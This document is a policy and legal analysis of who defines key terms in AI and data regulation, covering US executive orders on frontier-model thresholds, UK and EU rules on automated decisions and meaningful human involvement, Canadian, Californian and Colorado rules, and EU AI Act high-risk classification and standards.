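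Developers can then choose to ask the government whether a model they are still building meets the threshold. If it does, they can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". They can also help the government choose those partners. Trump rejected an earlier draft's 90-day window out of concern for innovation, according to the Brennan Center.

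The order defines "covered frontier model" only through this process, which tests only hacking ability. A model that could design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, whereas Biden's order covered both dangers. Section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. Like most executive orders, this one creates no legally enforceable rights against the government (Section 5), so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no claim under the order, though it can decline to take part.

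| | Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) | EU AI Act | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves the threshold | Commerce Department | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Director of the NSA |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models) | Presumption above 10^25, plus designation | Classified |
| Duty if covered | Compulsory reporting | Compulsory evaluation, risk reduction and reporting | Voluntary early access |
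| Large company (5 × 10^26) | Covered | Presumed covered | Unknown |
| Start-up (1.2 × 10^26) | Covered | Presumed covered | Unknown |
| Distiller (2 × 10^25) | Not covered | Presumed covered | Unknown |

A capability threshold could in principle cover the distiller, since its model may have inherited the larger model's hacking ability. The distiller would have to ask the government whether it is covered.

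The administration met its deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and the framework was unclassified but still unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House did not announce when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, the NSA wanted access to "all" models, but its deputy director did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

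That wish gives the NSA an interest in a low threshold, because it may get to examine each model it designates early. Officials close to the industry have an interest in a high one. Either pressure could move the threshold without anyone outside the government seeing the change. Outsiders can usually at least compare the old and new thresholds, whether the change was an honest update or a strategic redefinition, but they can't if the threshold is classified.

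Some of this secrecy is defensible. A published hacking benchmark would tell attackers which skills the government fears most, and a published pass mark would let developers train a model to score just below it. Neither point justifies the administration withholding the unclassified framework, which covers matters such as who gets access and on what terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy paper by Mingyan Liu, accepts that the benchmarks should stay classified. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake.

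Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Using an assessor would lengthen a process in which the government has only 30 days of access, and the centres work for the Defense Department, which also contains the NSA. But it would provide a second opinion, which the process now lacks. Liu also wants the government's standards institute to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

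The term "trusted partner" may matter more than the threshold. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a legal analysis, objects mainly that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have a model to themselves, so a model could stay indefinitely with the government and a few favoured companies. The order also has officials design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no other group. Large developers might welcome this system because it could shut out smaller competitors.

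### How voluntary the framework is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available sibling, Fable 5, for all foreign nationals. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the effect was to remove the models from public access altogether. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, a limit that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed to a government request. OpenAI launched the model more widely only after the administration approved it, in early July.

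The center, a progressive think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, but the sequence of events supports a weaker claim. Commerce was not penalizing Anthropic for refusing to join, because it acted before the classified testing process existed, apparently after another company warned it of a loophole in the models' safeguards. Still, any developer now considering whether to decline an invitation knows what Commerce did to Anthropic.

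The legal route also depended on a definition. A deeming clause in US export rules treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had stretched the law from transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this reading is strained, partly because the department had itself held that potential access is not a release. A Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the control list. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, though that definition would have suited its purpose better a year later.

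A court can review an executive label that has legal force. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, and the administration continued to fight the case. A "covered frontier model" designation has no legal force, so it is much harder to challenge in court.

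Outsiders have tried to get the framework released or explained. Senators wrote to the administration for information, and by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit, which Hale (2026) covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The allegation in that headline, that the framework could hide corruption, is unproven, and publishing the document would help to settle it. In September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had still not released the framework. Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it was still unreleased as of 13 October. Conner listed unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers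 from sharing models with other governments.

### Renaming AI without redefining it

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is almost the reverse of Order 14409. The administration publicised the new name, "Super Intelligence", as widely as it could but did not change what the term covers, so no company gained or lost a safety duty. The president had authority to change the wording only in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants kept their old wording.

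The change of vocabulary could still cause some confusion. A supplier may find "SI" in a federal tender but "AI" in the underlying statute and its own contracts, and have to work out whether the terms mean the same thing, which for now they should. Giella reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day with an order that keeps "artificial intelligence" in use across state agencies.

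The order's main power over definitions is the draft it commissioned from the president's science adviser, which was due by 28 November and could include changes to the statutory definition of AI. Wiley expects any new definition to affect laws such as the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. If the drafters adopted the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, an intellect beyond human abilities, a law that now covers nearly all AI would cover almost none of it. Congress would have to approve that change, and Representative Ted Lieu has predicted that members will not use "superintelligence" for ordinary AI.

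### What American law allows an agency to define

US agencies can set binding definitions faster than legislatures mainly when Congress or the White House has shortened the usual procedure. Public notice and comment can take several years. Economically significant rules also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that weighs costs against benefits and coordinates between agencies, and its review typically adds several months. Congress can pass a statute that limits the comment period or sets a deadline for the final rule, and the White House office can waive its own review.

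A court can still strike down a finished rule. A dispute over small electric motors shows what the Supreme Court changed in *Loper Bright* (2024). Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for these motors and had defined them using a technical standard from the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, but the definition did not settle how powerful a "small" motor could be. The department included motors of up to 3 horsepower, and the association sued to exclude those above 1 horsepower.

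In 2011 the court found that the statute was ambiguous about 2-horsepower motors and that the department's reading was reasonable. Under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if another reading was slightly better, so the judges did not have to decide whether the manufacturers had the better one. The motors had to meet the efficiency standard.

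A court today would first ask whether Congress had authorized the department to define the term. The statute told the department to prescribe tests and standards but did not expressly tell it to write a definition. The department could argue that the power to prescribe standards implies the power to define the term, but that argument would be less likely to succeed than it was in 2011. If it failed, the court would choose the reading more faithful to the statute, giving the department's view only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. If the court chose the manufacturers' reading, the 2-horsepower motor would no longer be subject to the standard, with no change to the statute or the motor.

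Suppose that Congress passed the performance test from California's first bill, which covered any model trained with enough compute to match the performance of a 10^26-operation model from 2024. An agency studies the latest algorithms and announces that 2 × 10^25 operations are now enough. A developer whose model used 3 × 10^25 sues, arguing that the right figure is 5 × 10^25. Under the old doctrine, the agency would have won if its estimate was reasonable. Today, unless the statute clearly gave the agency the task of setting the figure, a judge would have to choose between two sets of benchmark results, and might have to do so again each time the agency updated its estimate.

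Justice Elena Kagan warned of this in her dissent, predicting that courts would play a commanding role in questions such as "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers that somewhat overstated, since an agency would probably be safe under a statute with an express instruction like the one Order 14110 gave Commerce. Problems arise from gaps that Congress did not foresee. If a statute lets an agency adjust a threshold for training compute, and developers then make models more capable by having them use more compute while answering, the agency may have no power to count the extra compute. Fear of litigation may also make agencies more cautious than the law requires.

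Congress might respond with a very broad grant of power, but two constitutional doctrines limit such grants. One of them, the nondelegation doctrine, bars Congress from handing over legislative power. In practice, Congress has only had to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for violating the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in the details. The Court declined to move in that direction in June 2025, when it upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. If a later majority adopted his view, a statute that only told an agency to define "frontier model" would be vulnerable, and explaining the definition's purpose would make it much safer.

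The major questions doctrine is the greater danger for AI regulation. The Supreme Court first used the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear permission from Congress to push power generation away from coal. Under the doctrine, an agency cannot rely on old or vague statutory language to claim power over a question of great economic and political significance. Compulsory licensing of AI models under a general security statute would be an obvious target. Order 14409 invoked no statute, and according to Just Security's analysis, courts would therefore have immediately blocked any compulsory permit system.

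These doctrines therefore give a president a reason to prefer arrangements like Order 14409. A threshold in a voluntary framework needs no statute, comment period or White House cost review, and a court has little to strike down because nobody has to obey it. The doctrines were meant to limit how much unelected officials define, but they may have encouraged a threshold that the public cannot read.

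Congress could change that by delegating explicitly. A statute could name the agency that defines "frontier model", specify the harms the definition is meant to address, let the agency base the definition on capabilities as well as compute, and shorten the comment period for updates. Like Europe's law, it could also include a published threshold, a procedure for contesting it and a legislative veto. The Great American AI Act draft stops well short of this because it keeps the threshold itself under congressional control.

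## Who decides what counts as a significant decision or real human involvement

Laws on frontier models attach duties to a model or the company that trained it, while European data protection law attaches them to a decision. When software turns down a loan application or a benefit claim, the applicant's protection depends on how much the decision matters to them and how much of it a human really made. Neither can be counted the way training operations can, so someone has to judge. In the EU, regulators and courts have mostly done this. In the United Kingdom, a minister can now settle the question by regulation.

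### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can usually give their view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

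Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely", which an introductory passage of the regulation explains as meaning without any human intervention. Read literally, that would let a bank avoid Article 22 by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. European data protection regulators rejected that reading in their guidelines. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that the guidelines require the human's part to be meaningful and the human to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The word "meaningful" therefore comes from official guidance and does not appear in Article 22.

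Courts then have to apply that guidance to particular offices. Shoosmiths describes a recent Austrian case in which the court looked for signs that advisers really made the decisions. It gave weight to record-keeping, discussion of results with the people concerned, the offer of an independent review and training for advisers in reaching their own assessment.

The best-known ruling on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy. According to National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that a score is not a decision, because any harm comes from the lender's independent choice.

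That defence would have left OQ unable to get an explanation of the score, because the lender did not know how it worked and SCHUFA, which did, would have owed no explanation, having decided nothing. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to grant, refuse or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score almost always led to refusal, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling relied on that description.

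The judgment widened Article 22 without changing its wording, but it did not say how often a lender must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it. A lender that follows the score in 98 cases out of 100 surely does, and one that follows it in 55 probably does not. The German court waited 26 months for an answer after referring the case in October 2021, though the case concerned one question about one company.

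### The British power to decide by regulation

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, but new rulings from the EU's court no longer bind British judges. In June 2025 Parliament passed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

Article 22A writes the regulators' word "meaningful" into the statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and it is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to assess personal traits such as health, reliability or performance at work.

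The Act also reduced the restrictions that the definition triggers. The old Article 22 banned significant automated decisions, with exceptions. Organisations may now take most of them, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The ban now applies mainly to decisions that use "special category" data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion, again with exceptions.

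Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations about what these terms cover. The regulations may provide that in particular cases there "is, or is not, to be taken to be" meaningful human involvement, or that a given kind of decision does or does not count as similarly significant. A minister could use such deeming clauses to change how Article 22A applies without amending its text.

The drafters did set some limits. The second power covers only "similarly significant" effects, so regulations cannot exclude decisions that have a legal effect, such as refusing a welfare benefit. A third power lets the minister add safeguards but not amend the article that contains the existing ones. There is no comparable minimum for human involvement.

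Regulations under Article 22D go through the affirmative procedure, in which both Houses of Parliament must vote to approve the government's draft but cannot amend it. The minister must first consult the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, but need not follow the advice. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, notes that MPs last refused to approve an instrument under this procedure in 1978.

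The Act created a parallel power for policing in section 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. This power goes further because its regulations may amend the statutory definition. Police forces can also withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, if they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The minister can define meaningful human involvement here too, so one regulation could lower the standard for both the original decision and the reconsideration that replaces the safeguards.

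Parliament itself set a lower standard of human involvement for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The rule therefore does not apply if an officer could have looked at the file, even if the officer never did.

These provisions took effect for limited purposes when the Act became law on 19 June 2025, and fully on 5 February 2026.

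### The government's reasons

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, argued that the old Article 22 was unclear. She told peers that organisations did not know when they could automate a decision, and that some responded with "hollow attempts at token human involvement" (Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*).

In its memorandum on the powers in the bill, the UK Government argued that uses of automated decisions vary too much and change too fast for Parliament to settle each case in an Act. Its main example was profiling, where one official may treat a risk profile as background while another lets it determine the outcome. It said regulations could specify which uses count as automated, and that the power to define significant effects would let ministers keep up with what society expects.

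This argument has some merit. Under a bare standard, each organisation judges for itself whether its staff are meaningfully involved, and it may learn that it was wrong only if somebody complains and the regulator acts, which is unlikely. *Briefing* (delli Santi, 2025), a paper for the campaigners Open Rights Group, cites a disclosure that the regulator took regulatory action on one of the 25,582 complaints it received in 2024. Litigation is slow, as SCHUFA showed. A regulation could also protect people. If the minister provided that an official who cannot see a claimant's file is not meaningfully involved, that rule would bind every benefits office in the country at once.

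### "Is, or is not"

Many of the critics' objections concern two words, "is, or". The Conservative government had proposed the same power in an earlier data bill. In March 2024 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, moved an amendment to delete those words, as Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2024) records. The amendment would have let the minister declare only that something is *not* meaningful involvement, so regulations could have brought more decisions under the safeguards but not taken any out. That bill lapsed at the 2024 general election, and Labour's replacement brought the power back with the two words intact.

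In opposition, Labour had been uneasy about the power. Public Law Project, a legal charity, reminded MPs that Baroness Jones had tabled an amendment to the Conservative bill that would have required a reviewer with the necessary competence, training and understanding of the data, and the authority to alter the decision. As a minister, she argued for leaving the definition to regulations rather than putting it in the bill, according to Hansard.

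Public Law Project wanted to make her old wording a minimum that no regulation could alter. This was probably the best of the proposals. Deleting "is, or" would have stopped ministers from ever assuring an organisation that its review process is good enough, and giving such assurances was much of the reason the government wanted the power. A fixed minimum would have allowed them, provided the reviewers were competent and free to disagree.

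The charity also wanted to remove the power over significant effects. It feared that a minister might exclude the early stages of a process, such as automatically suspending someone's Universal Credit, a welfare payment, because a computer predicts fraud. That example may not be the strongest, since suspending a payment arguably has a legal effect, which the power does not cover. The danger is clearer for decisions that matter a great deal but change no legal right. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Policy briefing* (2025) cites an Italian case about the software that the delivery company Deliveroo used to manage more than 8,000 riders. The Italian data protection authority found that the software significantly affected the riders because it could allow or refuse them access to work. A British minister could use the power to specify that allocating shifts has no such effect.

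The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, proposed deleting both powers and having the regulator publish guidance on both terms, with examples, within six months. The institute worried that a future government could waive human involvement wherever people cannot practicably influence a system, or wherever their influence makes the results worse. The second justification would be easy to find, since the institute cites research showing that a human in the loop generally reduces accuracy. Guidance from the regulator would be less subject to current politics, but it would not bind a court, and this regulator has rarely enforced the existing rules.

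Delli Santi objected to the purpose of such powers, saying the previous government had defended them as a way for ministers to step in when courts interpreted the law in a way the government disliked. If a British court followed SCHUFA and treated credit scores as automated decisions, a minister could undo much of the ruling by specifying that a loan officer seeing the score counts as meaningful involvement.

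The government could have made the Article 22D power work in only one direction, as it did with another power in the same Act. Ministers can add new kinds of sensitive data to the special categories but cannot remove the existing ones, and the government cited this limit in its memorandum as a reason to trust them with the power. It did not explain why Article 22D needed to be different. Some of the criticism goes too far. Public Law Project described ministers as changing the term without parliamentary scrutiny, although both Houses have to vote. It also quoted the Lords committee that vets delegated powers as calling two other powers in the bill inappropriate, but cited no such finding against Article 22D.

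Peers tried again to amend the bill at its report stage in January 2025. The amendments listed in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) include one from Clement-Jones to remove the minister's powers over both terms. Another would have extended the safeguards from "solely" automated decisions to "predominantly" automated ones. The Conservative frontbench, whose party had first proposed the powers, asked that any human who intervenes have "sufficient competency and authority". None of these changes is in the Act. Clement-Jones also wanted the government to work with the regulator to define meaningful human involvement within six months, or explain why it need not. The minister offered a code of practice.

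The government appears not to have used either power so far. In April 2026 it used a different power to make regulations requiring the Information Commissioner to write that code. UK Parliament's *Code of Practice on Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2026) tracks their passage. The regulations define automated decision-making by reference to the new articles, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*, so a later deeming regulation would probably also change what the code covers. The regulator has also been rewriting its guidance. It opened a consultation on the guidance on 31 March 2026, Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

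### A refusal in six seconds

Suppose a council uses software to assess claims for help with rent. The software predicts how likely each claimant is to have misreported their income, and recommends paying or refusing. An official sees only a name, a recommendation and two buttons. She can overrule the software but cannot open the claimant's file. She spends about six seconds on each claim and has disagreed with the software in 4 of the last 5,000 cases. It recommends refusing a claimant called Daniel, and she clicks "refuse".

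Under the Act as it stands, the refusal is significant because it has a legal effect. The software's prediction is a form of profiling, and it determines the outcome of nearly every case. The official has the authority to change the result but lacks the information she would need to do so, which means her involvement is probably not meaningful. Daniel's refusal is therefore solely automated. The council must tell him about the decision, hear his representations, have a human intervene if he asks, and let him contest it. If the software had also used his medical records, the council would have needed his explicit consent or a legal basis backed by a substantial public interest.

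Suppose the minister makes a regulation, approved by both Houses, under which a decision on public benefits counts as having meaningful human involvement if an official can reject the software's recommendation before it takes effect. The official still clicks through 600 claims an hour and the software has not changed, but the refusal of Daniel's claim is no longer solely automated. The council owes him none of the four safeguards, and the restriction on using medical records no longer applies.

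Daniel could still appeal against the refusal under benefits law, and the council would still have to comply with equality law and the general principles of data protection. A job applicant rejected by a private employer's software would usually have no such appeal, so they would lose more under a similar regulation for hiring.

Daniel could also challenge the regulation itself, because British courts can strike down regulations that exceed the power Parliament granted. He would not get far by arguing that six seconds of attention is not meaningful, since Parliament authorised the minister to treat human involvement as meaningful when it might not otherwise be. He might do better to argue that the regulation was irrational or breached his right to privacy. Under Public Law Project's minimum, he would have had a much simpler argument, that the official does not understand the data.

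A minister could use the same power to make the opposite regulation, under which human involvement does not count as meaningful if the official cannot see the evidence. Daniel's position would then be beyond doubt, and the council would have to redesign the job or apply the safeguards.

### Canada's blank definition

Canada's government asked for a wider power than British ministers have, who can adjust two terms that already have an ordinary meaning and years of guidance behind them. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in June 2022, would have required anyone responsible for a "high-impact system" to assess and reduce the risk of harm and biased results. The bill left the cabinet to set the criteria for a high-impact system later, in regulations, so MPs had to consider the duty without knowing who would owe it.

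The government partly filled the gap in November 2023, when the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed listing seven classes of system, including those used in employment, health care and policing. The cabinet would still have been able to change the list. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### California narrows the trigger in drafting

In 2020 California voters approved a ballot initiative that told a new state privacy agency to regulate automated decision-making technology but did not define the phrase. The agency wrote its own definition and later narrowed it. The draft its board advanced in November 2024 covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses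 objected, and according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency not to stifle the industry. In May 2025 the agency dropped the wording on facilitating decisions. Its board unanimously approved the final rules on 24 July 2025 (Lowenstein Sandler, 2025).

The final rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Faegre Drinker (2025) shows that the rules define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement, so the word "substantially" adds less than it seems to. A recruiter who studies every file and still follows the software's score nineteen times in twenty is involved, so those decisions fall outside the rules. The draft would probably have covered them, because the software does a good deal to facilitate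 the result.

Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* warned that people could now opt out only where software fully replaces human judgment, and that companies would claim human supervision that existed in name only. The rules' test for reviewers partly addresses this. The council official in the example would fail the test because she sees only the software's recommendation. But the business still makes the first judgment about whether its own reviewers pass, a weakness shared by New York City's law on hiring software.

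The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed every reference to artificial intelligence from the rules. One commenter feared that companies would describe their algorithms as AI and claim to be exempt. The agency replied that the definition applies to any technology that processes personal information and replaces human decisions, including AI. Exchanges like this one are public and help explain why the trigger changed. According to Consumer Watchdog, the agency said it received 575 pages of comments from 70 entities in the last round alone. The agency can also reopen the question. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that board member Alastair Mactaggart reminded colleagues that "nothing is written in stone".

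### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado's legislators wrote their own trigger and replaced it before it took effect. The 2024 act applied to "high-risk" AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Lowenstein Sandler notes that its start date was delayed from February to 30 June 2026. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes a presidential order of December 2025 that singled out the Colorado law and told the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The AI company x.AI also sued. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

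Colorado's new act covers a technology only if it processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog. "Materially influence" is fairly broad, and a score that decides most job applications should meet it. Legislators lightened the law more by cutting duties than by changing this trigger. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* records that they dropped the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. The remaining duties are to disclose the use of the technology, keep records and give consumers certain rights. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosure requirements by that date.

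Two hypothetical recruiters show how these triggers differ in practice. Both use software that scores job applicants. One confirms each of the software's rejections in six seconds without opening the applicant's file. The other reads every file and usually agrees with the score.

| Rule | Hasty recruiter | Careful recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, after SCHUFA | Probably covered | Depends on how strongly the score drives the result |
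| UK Act as it stands | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| UK Act, if a regulation like the one in Daniel's case applied to hiring | Not covered | Not covered |
| California draft, November 2024 | Covered | Probably covered |
| California final rules | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Covered | Probably covered |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Probably covered | Possibly covered |

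California's narrower definition exempted the careful recruiter. That is easy to defend if the aim is to get people to read the files, but harder if careful readers also defer to software more than they realise. The hasty recruiter would be exempt only under the hypothetical British regulation, which would be the least visible of the changes. Colorado's legislators had to pass a bill openly repealing their own law, and California's agency had to publish each draft and answer its critics. A British minister would need one vote in each House on a short technical instrument, and the Act would still provide for safeguards whenever there was no meaningful human involvement.

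## Leaving the content of "high-risk" to standards bodies and experts

The British Parliament let one minister adjust the terms of its data law. The EU's AI Act spreads the power to define terms more widely. Legislators wrote the list of systems that count as high-risk, and the European Commission can amend parts of it. Two private standards organisations write the technical detail of what providers (the companies that put these systems on the market) must do.

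### Products and listed uses

Article 6(1) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a "safety component" of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The annex includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger would be a typical safety component.

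Other systems are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) summarises it. Some entries are quite precise. The credit entry covers software that judges whether a person is creditworthy but not software that detects financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The supermarket chain's software for scoring job applicants would fall under the employment entry, although Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk if it registers the system.

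Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A laws, the Act's duties apply alongside the product law. For products under Section B laws, which include cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into the product laws instead. If a law moves from Section A to Section B, its products are still classified as high-risk, but most of the Act no longer applies to them directly.

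### What the Commission can change

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if it falls in an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses there. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided overall protection does not fall. Article 6 gives the Commission a similar power over the conditions for claiming the exemption. Either Parliament or the Council can veto any of these changes, or a change to the Act's compute threshold, and can revoke the powers at any time.

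The Commission cannot add a new area to Annex III. An AI companion app for teenagers probably fits none of the existing areas, so adding such apps would take a new law, even if they turned out to be very harmful.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission another power. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where the product laws in Section A already protect people as well as the AI Act does, and which of the Act's duties can be limited as a result. A medical device could still count as high-risk but be subject to several fewer duties. No limit may reduce the Act's overall level of protection, but the Commission judges this itself, subject to the same veto.

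The European Commission also interprets the category. On 19 May it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), with examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The draft came more than three months after the original deadline of 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them, so a provider that disagrees with one of the examples will need a good argument for its regulator.

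### How a standard fills in a duty

Providers of high-risk systems have to meet requirements that legislators left general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU has written product law this way since 1985, putting essential requirements in the legislation and leaving technical details to harmonised standards.

The European Commission described the procedure in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a request to the standards organisations, which for AI are CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, set up in 2021, has experts draft a standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the result against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a provider that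 follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to show in some other way that it complies.

The standard affects how much work the high-risk label creates for a provider, which can matter as much as which systems get the label, something the standard does not determine. For example, the Act requires providers to examine their training data for bias. One standard might require the company that sells the supermarket chain its software to compare rejection rates for men and women, and to retrain the model if they differ by more than a set amount. Another might require only a written record that staff considered bias. Following either would give the company its presumption of conformity, provided the Commission accepted the standard, and the text of the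 Act would be the same in both cases.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management systems, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A Commission decision gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, shows that the draft reached public comment only in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027.

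### The case for standards bodies

In defence of this system, the Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people, many of whom work in industry. An engineer who has watched a medical image classifier fail could write a useful test of whether one still works when a hospital changes its scanner, but a legislator could not.

Consensus also has practical value. Companies are more likely to follow a method they helped write, and small firms that cannot afford lawyers get a list of steps instead of having to interpret the word "appropriate". The business association SME United told legislators that its members needed standards before the duties began.

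Differences between international standards and the AI Act weaken the argument that relying on standards bodies would let a company prepare one set of documents for several markets. European committees can adopt standards from the global bodies ISO and IEC, but the Commission examined the best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, and judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk. ISO's management standards address risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act addresses harm to the people a system affects. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants without anyone noticing could be a small risk to the firm selling it and a large one to the applicants.

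The rejection also shows that the Commission does not automatically accept what engineers produce. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. Commission officials also attend the committee's meetings as observers. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a draft that meets the law's requirements. It can refuse to endorse a bad standard or write its own "common specifications" instead, though it told the Ombudsman it was not planning to write any.

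### Who writes the standards

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group claimed that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

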